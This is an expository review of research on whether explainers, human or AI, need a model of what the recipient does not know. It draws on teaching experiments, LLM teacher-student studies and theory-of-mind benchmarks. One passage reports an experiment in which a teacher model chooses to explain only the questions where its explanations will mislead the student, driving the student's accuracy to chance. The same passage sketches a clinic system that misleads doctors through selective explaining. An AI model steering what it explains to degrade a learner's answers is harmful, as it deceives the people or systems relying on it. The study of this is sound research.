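Harootonian and colleagues report three experiments in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. In the first, participants worked through 20 graphs and their mirror images, each with a new learner, and got no feedback. They scored 1 for revealing the link with the highest expected gain and proportionally less for a worse one. Their average scores formed two clusters. The higher scorers' choices fit the model that infers what the learner is missing, while the lower scorers' choices fit simple rules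 that ignore the learner. An average over all participants would therefore describe neither group well.

The second experiment showed that people also adapt their strategy to the environment, and the third tried to change that strategy through practice. Participants first practised on 15 graphs. Some had graphs where following the rule of picking the link with the most points always led them to the best link, while the others had graphs where it led them to a much worse one. All participants then taught on five graphs where the rule was misleading. Those who had practised where the rule worked relied on it more and taught worse.

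Before revealing a link during practice, some participants had to mark three links that the learner might not know. They taught better than people without this task, even on the final graphs, where nobody had to mark anything. Another group marked three links attached to the highest points instead. They relied more on the rule, which could make their teaching on the final graphs worse. The comparison shows that marking links helped only when it directed attention to what the learner did not know.

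So some people who teach by rule can reason about the learner but don't. Harootonian and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of working out what somebody else knows. A simple rule is also often good enough, as it was for the learner who went 0–1–5–8.

A prompt to think about the learner improved teaching on the graphs, but at the helpdesk a form with random ratings, which should also have made experts think about their layperson, improved nothing. This is probably because the two groups of explainers had different evidence. The graph teachers could see the path the learner had taken, and the prompt made them use it. The helpdesk experts began with a question that somebody else had worded, which contained no clue about the person who sent it, so thinking harder about that person could not give them more information. The clinic's system may likewise have a record of the doctor's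 earlier prescriptions and fail to use it, or it may have no evidence of what the doctor knows.

The learner in the graph experiments was a program that always took the best path it knew, and the scores measure how well a teacher's choice would serve such a learner. Teachers who assume the learner behaves this way are therefore bound to score higher. No human learned anything from these teachers. The helpdesk experiment had real learners but offered no way to examine the experts' reasoning, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone.

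### What children choose to teach

Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon gave children the similar problem of choosing which of two toys to teach someone else. The researchers varied how rewarding each toy was and how hard it would be to figure out. Stanford News (2019) reports that children aged five to seven chose to teach things that were rewarding and hard for the learner to discover alone. Their choices fit a model in which the teacher weighs the learner's effort and rewards, though this doesn't prove that the children weighed them.

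The learner did not know how either toy worked, so the children could not choose which one to explain from that alone. They also needed some idea of which toy the learner would not figure out without them. In the clinic, the doctor has not seen the blood test and has not connected ramipril with ibuprofen. She can look up the test in a few seconds, so if the screen has room for only one sentence, it should probably be about the two drugs.

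The link that Bass and colleagues found between children's theory-of-mind scores and their choice of evidence supports the same conclusion. However, it is a correlation, and they did not test whether improving a child's theory of mind also improves the child's teaching.

### Teaching a robot that learns differently

A recipient model can also cover how the recipient learns. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. The robot had to fill a grid of nine squares so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. Participants taught it by showing it three tokens at a time, up to 25 times. If all three tokens were blue, the robot learned "blue", and if they all had different shapes, it learned the idea of different shapes. Participants had to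 work out for themselves that the robot learned this way. Each time they showed it tokens, they also typed what they intended to teach, in at most ten words. The robot never saw this text.

The participants were in three groups of 50. In the first, a program compared the typed intention with what the robot had learned and gave positive feedback only if they matched. In the second, participants heard only whether the robot had learned something. The third group got neither kind of feedback. If someone wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, the robot would learn "small", and that person would get negative feedback in the first group and positive feedback in the second.

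The groups taught the robot an average of 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 concepts out of 13. The first group's lead over the third is clear. Its lead over the second is barely significant on a one-sided test and would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test.

Richter and colleagues conclude that feedback on intentions gave people a better understanding of how the robot learns, because people taught it more as time went on. Their questionnaire does not support this. Asked on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning, the first group averaged 2.06 and the other two 2.24 and 2.28. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they found no better explicit understanding. They also mention the simpler explanation that the feedback kept people from pursuing strategies that had worked by accident. If so, the participants taught better without a better recipient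 model, or at least without one they could report.

### How the explainer's picture changes during an explanation

Researchers at Paderborn University used interviews to try to follow an explainer's beliefs about a person through a whole conversation, which none of the experiments above does. In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024), Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues studied nine students who each explained the board game Quarto to a stranger, without the game on the table. They interviewed each student before the student met the recipient and again afterwards. They also showed each student a video of the explanation, pausing it at important moments to ask what the recipient had known or needed just then. *Adding Why to What?* (2023) had used the same video method on earlier explanations of Quarto.

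Before the meeting, the explainers had many assumptions about what the recipient would know and enjoy, often based on their own knowledge of games, as Nickerson's theory would predict. At first the explainers did most of the talking. Then the recipients began to ask questions, and the explainers came to base their picture of the recipients on what the recipients said. Schaffer and colleagues counted the passages in the video interviews that dealt with the recipient's interests. At the start of the explanations, 11 of 27 such passages concerned an interest that the recipient had voiced. The count was 68 of 89 in the middle and 27 of 29 at the end.

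The explainers were particularly bad at anticipating questions about the point of a rule. In Quarto, each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place, and one recipient asked, "Why should I give you that piece so that you can win?" Stating the rule had created a new gap in the recipient's understanding, much as in Rohlfing and colleagues' account, in which two people build an explanation together.

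Explainers often stopped even though they believed the recipient still had gaps. Some of these gaps seemed unimportant to them, and others seemed impossible to close without playing. This is a sensible use of a recipient model, since a gap only needs filling if it matters for the explanation's purpose. But many explainers noticed gaps only when they watched the video. Several times, explainers said they had been too busy producing the explanation to attend to the other person. The experts at the helpdesk had time to think between messages, unlike a doctor with a patient in front of her.

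Schaffer and colleagues call an accurate representation of the recipient's knowledge and interests "absolutely mandatory" in explanations. Their interviews cannot show this, because the study did not test whether recipients understood more when the explainer had a better picture of them. An explainer who is asked "What does the other person not know yet?" will also come up with some answer, whether or not it guided the explanation. The researchers had also asked the recipients to take an active part, so the explainers had much more information about them than they would have had about a patient who only nods politely.

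### Whether explainers need a recipient model

The experiments count against the strong version of the modelling claim, because they show that an explainer can succeed without detailed knowledge of the particular recipient. Laypersons whose experts had no ratings of their knowledge still gained about two thirds as much as those whose experts had correct ratings. The teachers in Putnam's study followed a script. In the graph task, some people ignored the learner and still picked a useful link when the graph was favourable.

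These experiments cannot show whether an explainer could do without any recipient model. The experts without ratings knew that they were writing to laypersons and could read the questions the laypersons sent back. Putnam's teachers knew roughly what children find hard about addition. Experimenters cannot switch off an adult's theory of mind to see how the explanations change.

There is fairly good evidence that an accurate model of the recipient helps. The main support comes from the helpdesk studies, because they changed what the explainers knew and measured what real people learned. The benefit should be largest when gaps in knowledge vary between recipients and the recipient can't point them out, as with a false belief.

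Yet human explainers are worst at diagnosing false beliefs, where the philosophical argument for modelling the recipient is strongest. If tutors mostly fail to notice misconceptions, their success cannot be evidence that they represent them. A designer who copied human explainers faithfully would copy this failure too. The clinic's system might do better to ask the patient, before explaining anything, whether she thinks a painkiller from the supermarket could harm her.

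## Experiments in which one language model teaches another

When the student is a language model, an experimenter can try different explanations on the same gap in its knowledge. This isn't possible with a helpdesk customer, who can't be made to forget an earlier explanation. The model stays the same unless somebody retrains it, and an explanation affects it only while it is in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. The experimenter can therefore delete an explanation and ask the same question again with no explanation, a better one or a false one.

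A student model also computes a probability for each possible answer. If an explanation raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.45, the experimenter can see the effect even though the student still answers wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses such probabilities to train teachers, rewarding explanations that make the correct solution more probable for the student. But a teacher could earn that reward by repeating the solution, which would not help the student with the next question. A second part of the reward therefore favours explanations whose steps make sense to a student that has seen only the question.

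### Choosing which questions to explain

Saha and colleagues ran the first direct test of the claim with students of this kind. They used three sets of questions. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five possible answers, and GSM8k has arithmetic word problems. The teachers and students were Flan-T5 and LLaMA models. The largest had 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all were far weaker than current models.

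Without help, a student wrote out its own reasoning and then answered. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced that reasoning. The explanations contained background facts or steps but not the answer. In GSM8k the last step is the answer, so the teacher passed on only the first step. Saha and colleagues also gave the teacher a communication budget, which limited the share of questions it could explain, and varied it from 0% to 100%.

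On StrategyQA, the smaller Flan-T5 model answered 58% of the questions correctly with its own reasoning and 63% when the larger one explained every question. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters improved from 61% to 69% with explanations from the largest LLaMA. Explanations from a weaker model lowered the larger Flan-T5 model's accuracy from 68% to 62%.

At budgets below 100%, these teachers explained questions picked at random, so they needed no recipient model. To pick better ones, Saha and colleagues had the teacher estimate the *expected utility* of each explanation:

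Û = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre

Here ĉ_pre is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the student would give to the correct answer after the student's own reasoning, and ĉ_post is the same estimate after the teacher's explanation. To make these estimates, the teacher reads a few earlier questions with the student's reasoning and answers, and then imitates the student on a new question, once with reasoning of the kind the student would write and once with the teacher's explanation instead.

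Suppose the teacher estimates that its explanation would raise the student's confidence in the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9 on one question and from 0.85 to 0.9 on another, but lower it from 0.8 to 0.4 on a third. The expected utilities are 0.6, 0.05 and −0.4. A teacher that can explain only one question should pick the first, and it should not explain the third even if it can explain all three.

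The table gives the smaller Flan-T5 model's accuracy on StrategyQA for different ways of choosing questions. The starting point is always 58.5%.

| Questions the teacher explains first | 20% budget | 40% budget | 60% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 60.4% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Those where the teacher is surest of its own answer | 58.7% | 60.1% | 57.4% |
| Lowest simulated confidence before explaining | 64.2% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
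| Highest simulated confidence after explaining | 64.8% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Highest expected utility | 67.8% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| Lowest true confidence before explaining | 68.3% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Highest true utility | 76.6% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Lowest expected utility | 53.0% | 51.1% | 50.8% |

At the 20% budget, expected utility beat random choice by about 7 points. Roughly half of that gain came from picking questions that the student would probably get wrong alone, and the rest came from also predicting the explanation's effect. Ranking questions by the teacher's confidence in its own answers, which ignores the student, was no better than random choice.

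The formula uses the student's confidence in the correct answer, so the teacher needs that answer. Having it also helps the teacher avoid giving bad explanations, because an explanation that points to the wrong answer will usually have a low ĉ_post. Some of the gain therefore probably came from holding back the teacher's mistakes rather than from finding the student's gaps. When the Flan-T5 teacher used its own answers in place of the correct ones, its lead over random choice at the 20% budget shrank to about 2 points. The largest LLaMA, which makes fewer mistakes, kept a lead of about 4 points, almost as large as before.

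The student could also report its true confidence so that the teacher doesn't have to guess. With true utility, accuracy at the 20% budget rose to over 76%, so the teacher's simulation of the student was far from perfect. But measuring true utility means showing the student every explanation first, which defeats the purpose of a budget. Asking the student how it would answer before explaining anything is more practical, and at the 40% budget it led to 80% accuracy, against 71% for the simulation.

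### Fitting the explanation to the student

To personalize the teacher's explanations, Saha and colleagues gave it examples of human explanations that had turned the student's wrong answer into a right one, each paired with the student's own unhelpful reasoning. For comparison, they gave an unpersonalized teacher human explanations chosen at random. Both teachers picked which questions to explain by expected utility.

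Personalizing raised the Flan-T5 student's accuracy at the 20% budget from 67.8% to 69.3%, and its best result at any budget from 71.3% to 72.6%. In a further test with the largest and smallest LLaMA models, the gain was 2.4 points, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if personalizing had no effect (p = 0.09). Saha and colleagues conclude that the effect may be small. The first version of their paper was subtitled "Teacher Explanations Improve Students via Theory of Mind", and in the final version they changed "Theory of Mind" to "Personalization".

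One might expect this design to have a small effect. The examples show what helped this student with other questions, but the prompt contains no diagnosis of what the student lacks on the new question, and the teacher never has to name a missing fact or a false belief. The teacher could follow the examples just by copying their style. In the samples that Saha and colleagues print, the personalized explanations are shorter, simpler and more to the point.

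One question was whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The unpersonalized teacher wrote that she is an American actress and that the university is a private Ivy League school, and the student answered no. The personalized teacher wrote that she attended Princeton, and the student answered yes. The personalized explanation is better for almost anybody who does not know where she studied. To show that it fits this student in particular, Saha and colleagues would have had to give it to a different student and find that it helped less, but they did not make that comparison.

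Explanations that people had written without any particular student in mind were much more effective than the teacher models' explanations. When the smaller Flan-T5 model received one for every question, its accuracy rose from 58% to 82%. The people had an advantage, because they were explaining answers they knew to be correct, while the models had to work the answers out. Still, the result suggests that making the models' explanations more accurate would have helped more than tailoring them to the student.

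The evidence for choosing *when* to explain is better. The advantage of expected utility was several times as large, and it also appeared on CommonsenseQA and GSM8k. With expected utility, the smaller Flan-T5 model even raised the larger one's accuracy from 68% to 71% at the 20% budget, although it had lowered that accuracy when it explained everything.

### New questions and harmful teachers

In all of these tests, the student had just read an explanation of the question it was answering. Saha and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped with questions the teacher had not explained. In each of five rounds, the largest LLaMA added two explained questions to the prompt of the smallest. The student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%.

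Some of that gain came from seeing more solved questions. Students who saw questions and answers without explanations reached 58% after five rounds, so the explanations added about 4 points. When the student's prompt contained its own explanations instead of the teacher's, its accuracy fell slightly, from 56% to 54%. Producing explanations had helped the three-year-olds in Wellman and Amsterlaw's experiment, but those children also saw the right answers, while the student's prompt contained its own predictions, right or wrong.

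A teacher that can predict the effect of its explanations can identify both where they will help and where they will hurt. Saha and colleagues reversed the ranking so that the teacher explained the questions with the *lowest* expected utility first. The student's accuracy fell to 53% at the 20% budget and to 51% at 60%, which is about chance for yes-or-no questions.

To do this, the teacher only had to choose the questions on which its ordinary explanations would mislead the student. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues had the teacher imitate false explanations, such as one in which strawberries grow high up on a tree. This lowered the student's accuracy by only 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary explanations, and the student still did better than with no explanations. In these experiments, the choice of which questions to explain mattered more than the content of the explanations,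 both when the teacher helped the student and when it misled it.

The clinic's system could mislead in the same way if it could explain any warning but did so only when a doctor was about to overrule a warning that was mistaken. Even if each explanation were the system's best attempt, reading them would make doctors prescribe worse.

### Teaching people and programs that have misconceptions

An experimenter who wants to test whether a teacher can diagnose a false belief needs students whose false beliefs are known. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) used simulated students that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, each with a misconception hidden from the teacher. In one task, some students multiplied fractions but kept a common denominator unchanged, as if adding, getting 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Others added the numerators and the denominators separately, as if multiplying,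 getting 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4. The teacher set one problem at a time, saw the student's answer and then revealed the correct one.

Ross and Andreas built a teacher called ATOM for this task. After each answer, ATOM works out which type of student would be most likely to have given the answers so far. It then picks the problem that should most increase such a student's belief in the correct rule. Ross and Andreas compared ATOM with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt described the possible student types and asked GPT-4 to infer which one it was teaching.

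With the simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a similar teacher that knew the student's type from the start. GPT-4 did better than a teacher that picked problems at random but worse than ATOM, even when Ross and Andreas told GPT-4 which misconception the student had. GPT-4's weakness therefore lay partly in how it used a correct diagnosis.

GPT-4 became worse at diagnosing students as lessons went on. In a task about guessing a mathematical function, with two types of student, it identified the right type 64% of the time after 10 examples but only 53% after 40. Ross and Andreas attribute this to a bias towards recent evidence. A student who is learning stops making the mistakes that reveal their type, so a teacher has to remember the early ones.

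They then tried the function task on people. Participants had ten minutes to work out what a mystery machine did to numbers, and a misleading hint had given each of them one of two false beliefs about it. ATOM identified the false belief 71% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4, which is little better than guessing. Yet people learned about equally well from both, and better than from random examples.

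GPT-4 seems to have made up for its poor diagnoses by tending to start with small numbers, in which people probably find it easier to see a pattern. ATOM began with large numbers because they rule out more wrong answers. GPT-4's choice was sensible for learners in general, whatever a particular learner believed, much like the curriculum scripts of Putnam's teachers. An explainer can apparently compensate for a poor model of the individual with a good sense of what most people find easy.

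A recipient may also organize the same facts differently from the explainer. Suppose the doctor tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and expects her to avoid similar drugs too. The doctor groups painkillers by how they act, so naproxen is close to ibuprofen. The patient groups them by where she buys them, so the closest drug is paracetamol, which sits on the same supermarket shelf. She may stop taking paracetamol, which is safe for her, and keep taking her prescribed naproxen.

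Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, studied this problem with items on a grid. The teacher and the student saw the same items in different arrangements. The teacher revealed one labelled example of each category, and the student had to label the rest. The simulated students were simple programs that gave each item the label of the nearest example. Students did better when the two arrangements matched more closely. A teacher with some wrong labels but an arrangement similar to the student's could be more useful than an accurate teacher with a different arrangement.

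An experiment with 480 people gave broadly similar results. A teacher who made no mistakes but whose arrangement matched the student's poorly (0.3 on the researchers' scale) did about as well as one who mislabelled 40% of the items but whose arrangement matched better (0.8). The pattern was less clear when the categories formed columns, because many people did not simply copy the nearest label.

A teacher's arrangement can match a student's by luck. Another patient who groups painkillers as this one does could explain the problem to her without modelling her. A teacher whose arrangement differs has to work out the student's. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers that did this, and they did very well with a single student. Average accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew, because the same examples had to serve students with different arrangements. The text that the clinic prints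 under every kidney warning has the same problem, since it has to serve patients who group painkillers differently.

### Whether a good teacher has a model of the learner

In the graph teaching task, the teacher sees a learner's path through a graph and reveals one link. Harootonian and colleagues gave the task to 12 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran most models 30 to 40 times on the same 20 graphs and mirror images that people had worked through. Like the higher-scoring group of people, most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, which infers what the learner is missing.

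Harootonian and colleagues then compared each run with several mathematical models of teaching, using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable parameters. The Bayes-optimal teacher best fit the choices of most language models. For a few, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were more mixed, as they were for people.

They also gave the models the prompt that had improved people's teaching, a request for three links the learner might not know. The models generally marked sensible links, but this did not reliably improve their teaching. Some taught worse, in a few cases even when they revealed a link immediately after marking the gaps. Identifying a gap and acting on it seem to be separate skills in these models, as they were for GPT-4 in Ross and Andreas's experiment.

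The prompt may also have failed because many of the models already scored near the top and had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues also suggest that the mental effort that leads people to take shortcuts may not apply to language models in the same way. If so, a reminder to think about the learner would help only people.

Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit to the Bayes-optimal teacher does not prove that a language model represents what the learner knows. The model may have learned a complicated rule that maps paths and points directly to good links. The instructions also told the models that the learner had taken the best path available to them, and included several examples of good advice. To distinguish such a rule from real inference, they suggest using graphs on which shortcuts fail, or learners who behave in unfamiliar ways. A learner who sometimes overlooks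 a link they know would be a good test, because the teacher would have to adjust its inference to account for this.

Someone choosing a tutor may do as well with one that follows a rule as with one that models the learner, if the rule gives the right advice for every learner. The difference matters when a learner is unlike any the rule has covered.

### A teacher that tests its student

In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) made the model of the recipient explicit and compared teaching with and without it. Their student was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working as an agent on tasks such as renaming files and restocking a shop. It worked through a *harness*, software that supplies tools to a model and limits what it can do. This harness allowed at most ten steps per task and dropped older messages from view. A student that knows how to restock a shop can still fail here because it lacks a procedure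 that suits these limits. For example, it may check the items one at a time until it runs out of steps.

The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote short procedures for the harness to show the student before later tasks. A procedure entered the student's library only if the student did better with it than without it on practice tasks. In one condition, the teacher saw the student's failures and wrote procedures from them. In the other, it also kept a record of the student's strengths and weaknesses and its hypotheses about why the student failed, and tested these hypotheses with small experiments.

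In a run with a weaker pair of models, Qwen3-14B conducted one of these small experiments while teaching Qwen3-8B. The student had run out of steps on restocking tasks, so the teacher varied the number of items. The student succeeded with two items and failed with five or more. The teacher then wrote a procedure that began by fetching all the stock levels in a single query. The student then completed 92% of the restocking tasks, against 8% with no teaching. The teacher without a recipient model told the student to check each item's stock, and the student completed none of the tasks.

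Over four main runs with the stronger pair, the student completed 75.0% of tasks with no teaching, 81.0% with a teacher that had no recipient model and 86.5% with a teacher that had one. The teacher with the recipient model did better than the one without in every run, by 10.0, 2.5, 0.8 and 8.3 points. A standard t-test on these four differences gives a p-value of about 0.09, the same as in Saha and colleagues' test of personalizing. A run with more tasks gave a lead of 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 7.7. The recipient model probably helped, but these averages alone are not enough to be sure.

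In one of two more informative tests, Liu and Wu swapped the libraries that Claude Sonnet 5 had written for two different students. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 93% of tasks with the library written for it and 83% with the one written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also did better with its own library, but only by about 3 points. Saha and colleagues' study did not include this comparison, which indicates that some of the teaching did fit the particular student.

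In the other test, the teacher received a false description of the student, either as one of the strongest models available or as a tiny one that needed help with everything. The teacher still saw the student's real failures, but none of the 48 procedures it wrote passed the practice test. In the four main runs, the teacher with no recipient model had 13 of its procedures in use at the end, and the one with an accurate model had 15. So a badly wrong recipient model was worse than none, which the helpdesk experiment could not establish for people. The false descriptions were much further from the truth than most misjudgements of a real person would be, and Liu and Wu say that milder errors still need testing.

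How much the recipient model helped also depended on the student. A very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, completed 12% of tasks however it was taught. Two strong students that already completed nearly 90% of tasks gained no more when the teacher had a recipient model than when it didn't. In a small side experiment, a student that wrote procedures from its own failures had one fewer success in 72 attempts than a student taught by a stronger model that used a recipient model. An outside explainer may therefore add little when learners can see their own failures and work out what to change.

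### What a model student leaves out

Saha and colleagues' student could not ignore the teacher, because the teacher's explanation replaced the student's own reasoning and the student had to answer from it. A patient can disbelieve an explanation, skim it or ask what a word means. The student's fall to chance accuracy shows what a harmful teacher can do to a recipient that accepts every explanation. People may be harder to mislead, or easier if the explanation confirms what they already think.

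A language model that is being taught also does not have to remember the lesson. Liu and Wu's harness showed the student the relevant procedures again before every task. In *TeachBench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had models teach topics from the Chinese college entrance exam to a smaller model, which could reread the whole lesson during the test. A patient, by contrast, has to remember in the supermarket what her doctor told her last week. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) finds that language models can improve people's learning, but that the benefit depends partly on whether a study measures immediate performance, retention or the ability to use the knowledge elsewhere.

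A model student's gaps may also differ in kind from a person's. In TeachBench, the best teacher raised the student's mathematics score by 7.6 points, but listing the relevant topics alone raised it by 4.4. Li and colleagues also let the student try each question up to 64 times. Lessons improved its first attempts much more than its chance of getting a question right at least once in many attempts. The lessons apparently made the student more reliable on many questions it could already solve some of the time, whereas a patient who has never heard of a filtration rate will not explain it correctly however many times she tries.

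Some researchers instead ask a capable model to play a learner who knows less. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones in mathematics tutoring and found that prompted models imitated the real students poorly. Training on real dialogues helped, but the results remained limited. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a *competence paradox*, in which a capable model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the instruction to be ignorant. It also cites a study in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if its designers specify what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes.

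Attentive student models that state exactly what they did not understand would make some explainers look better than they are. The explainer would not have to notice the lack of understanding by itself, which is the difficult part of explaining something to a polite patient.

Tests on simulated students, even carefully specified ones, can favour a teacher that is no better for people. In Ross and Andreas's experiment, simulated students learned more efficiently from ATOM than from GPT-4, but people learned about equally well from both.

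## Tests of whether language models know what a person does not know

Explaining is easier for a teacher model that can repeatedly test explanations on its student than for a clinic system that has only two lines of text from one patient. The claim about theory of mind matters in practice only if a system like the clinic's can form a model of a human recipient. Few tests measure this directly. Researchers have mostly asked language models about characters in stories, had them write for readers with a given level of education, or searched the models' internal states for estimates of the user.

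### What characters in stories do not know

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a dispute that began in 2023. Michal Kosinski gave language models forty false-belief tasks that a research assistant had written from scratch, so that the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman slightly changed tasks of this kind. In one original task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled the person. He concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind. In 2025, Pi and colleagues traced many of these errors to a poor understanding of the physical world. When they stated explicitly that a person can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared.

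*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) extended testing from identifying a person's belief to using that belief to predict and judge the person's behaviour. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories don't say that the person is unaware, so a model has to infer it. Each story comes with three questions. For this one, they are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

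The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which a later version of the paper added. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
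| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o could nearly always tell that the character did not know, but it predicted the character's behaviour no better than chance. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the toolbox contained a snake, so the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It attributed its own knowledge of the snake to the neighbour, which is the same curse of knowledge that the helpdesk experts had to contend with.

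The scores for the third question are harder to interpret. Every character in these stories is unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tended to answer in the negative would do very well on the first and very badly on the third without using any information about Mary. This tendency can't explain the whole gap, because most models also did much worse on the second question than on the first, and the second offers a choice between two actions rather than yes or no.

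An explainer also has to predict what follows from a person's ignorance. The clinic's system must recognise both that the patient has never heard of a filtration rate and that she may therefore ignore the warning and buy ibuprofen on the way home. When predicting behaviour, the models did better in stories about healthcare products than in most others. Gu and colleagues think this may be because safety training made the models more sensitive to health topics.

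Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped it much more with the second than telling it to think step by step or to consider everybody's mental state. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment, while GPT-4o rose from 50% to 83% and from 15% to 42%. The reminder contained only what the model had already produced, so a designer could have the system write down what the person does not know before it predicts what the person will do.

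In SimpleToM's stories, the experimenter has already picked out the one piece of ignorance that matters and asks about it, so the test does not show whether a model could pick it out itself. There are thousands of things a patient does not know about her kidneys, her tablets and the clinic's software, and an explainer has to notice that her belief about supermarket medicines is the one to ask about.

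In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small open models to find out whether models lack the ability to use what they recognize about a person or have it and fail to apply it. Llama-3.1-8B recognized the character's state of mind in 99% of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 29%. Its predictions were correct in 63% of the stories with a reminder, and in 70% with a reminder and very brief extra training before each question. At least on this task, much of the failure therefore came from not applying an ability the model already had.

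When Saxena and colleagues added a similar question and its answer to Llama's prompt, its score rose from 29% to 66% on predicting behaviour but fell from 26% to 14% on judgment. Scores also depend on how the model is tested. Gu and colleagues had found 55% on judgment for the same Llama model, and the difference may be because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer.

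One of their other tests, DynToM, follows people whose beliefs and feelings change from scene to scene. This is closer to explaining, since a recipient's knowledge changes with every reply. Llama scored 20% on it, and 33% with worked examples. GPT-oss-20B never scored above about 14%, roughly the result of guessing among seven or eight answers. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so their low scores are a poor guide to what a clinic could buy. The scores do show that a model can be nearly perfect at naming a static belief but very poor at tracking a belief as it changes.

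### Acting on a partner's ignorance

People who must make the same choice without talking tend to look for an option that each expects the other to pick, called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) uses this idea in a test that does not resemble a psychology textbook story. Two copies of the same language model, each with a profession, see the same four words in random order and win if they choose the same one.

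Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. Both players learn from the instructions exactly who knows what, and should choose accordingly.

| Who knows the partner's profession | Expected choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | *Stitches*, which suits both | Nearly always | Less than half the time |
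| Only the tailor | *Scalpel*, because the surgeon cannot know that *fabric* or *stitches* would suit the partner | Nearly always | About 20–30% |
| Neither | *Bicycle*, which favours no profession | Had trouble unless told to think about the partner | 10–30% if told to think about the partner, otherwise almost never |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on 90 games each, one for each combination of ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model among them. The others were the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters.

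When only the tailor knows, the surgeon can play correctly by choosing the surgeon's own word without considering the tailor. The tailor's task is harder because it requires giving up both the most natural word and the one that seems to suit both players. If the surgeon always chose *scalpel* and the tailor chose at random, they would succeed 25% of the time, which is about how often most models succeeded. Rocca and colleagues found that the failures came mainly from the player who knew more, who still chose *fabric* or *stitches*.

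Gemini 3.1 Pro also labeled the errors in the players' written reasoning. In games where only one player knew, models most often misstated or ignored what the partner knew. In games where neither did, they tended to assume that what seemed obvious to them would also seem obvious to the partner. In many cases, a model tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word. SimpleToM, a very different task, showed the same gap between recognizing that a person does not know something and acting on it.

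Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because it also wrote the professions and the word lists. The associations it had to find were its own, and its partner was a copy of itself. Nobody has yet played the game with people, and a human tailor and surgeon who knew nothing about each other might not settle on *bicycle*. Two players who both choose *stitches* also win, though Rocca and colleagues count such a match as accidental when it is not the expected one.

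Still, the tailor's task resembles what an explainer does after finding a gap in the recipient's knowledge. A kidney specialist does something similar when she drops the word "filtration" because the patient has never met it. But the game does not test finding the gap, because its instructions include the statement, in capital letters, that the partner does not know who the tailor is. A patient's messages include no such statement.

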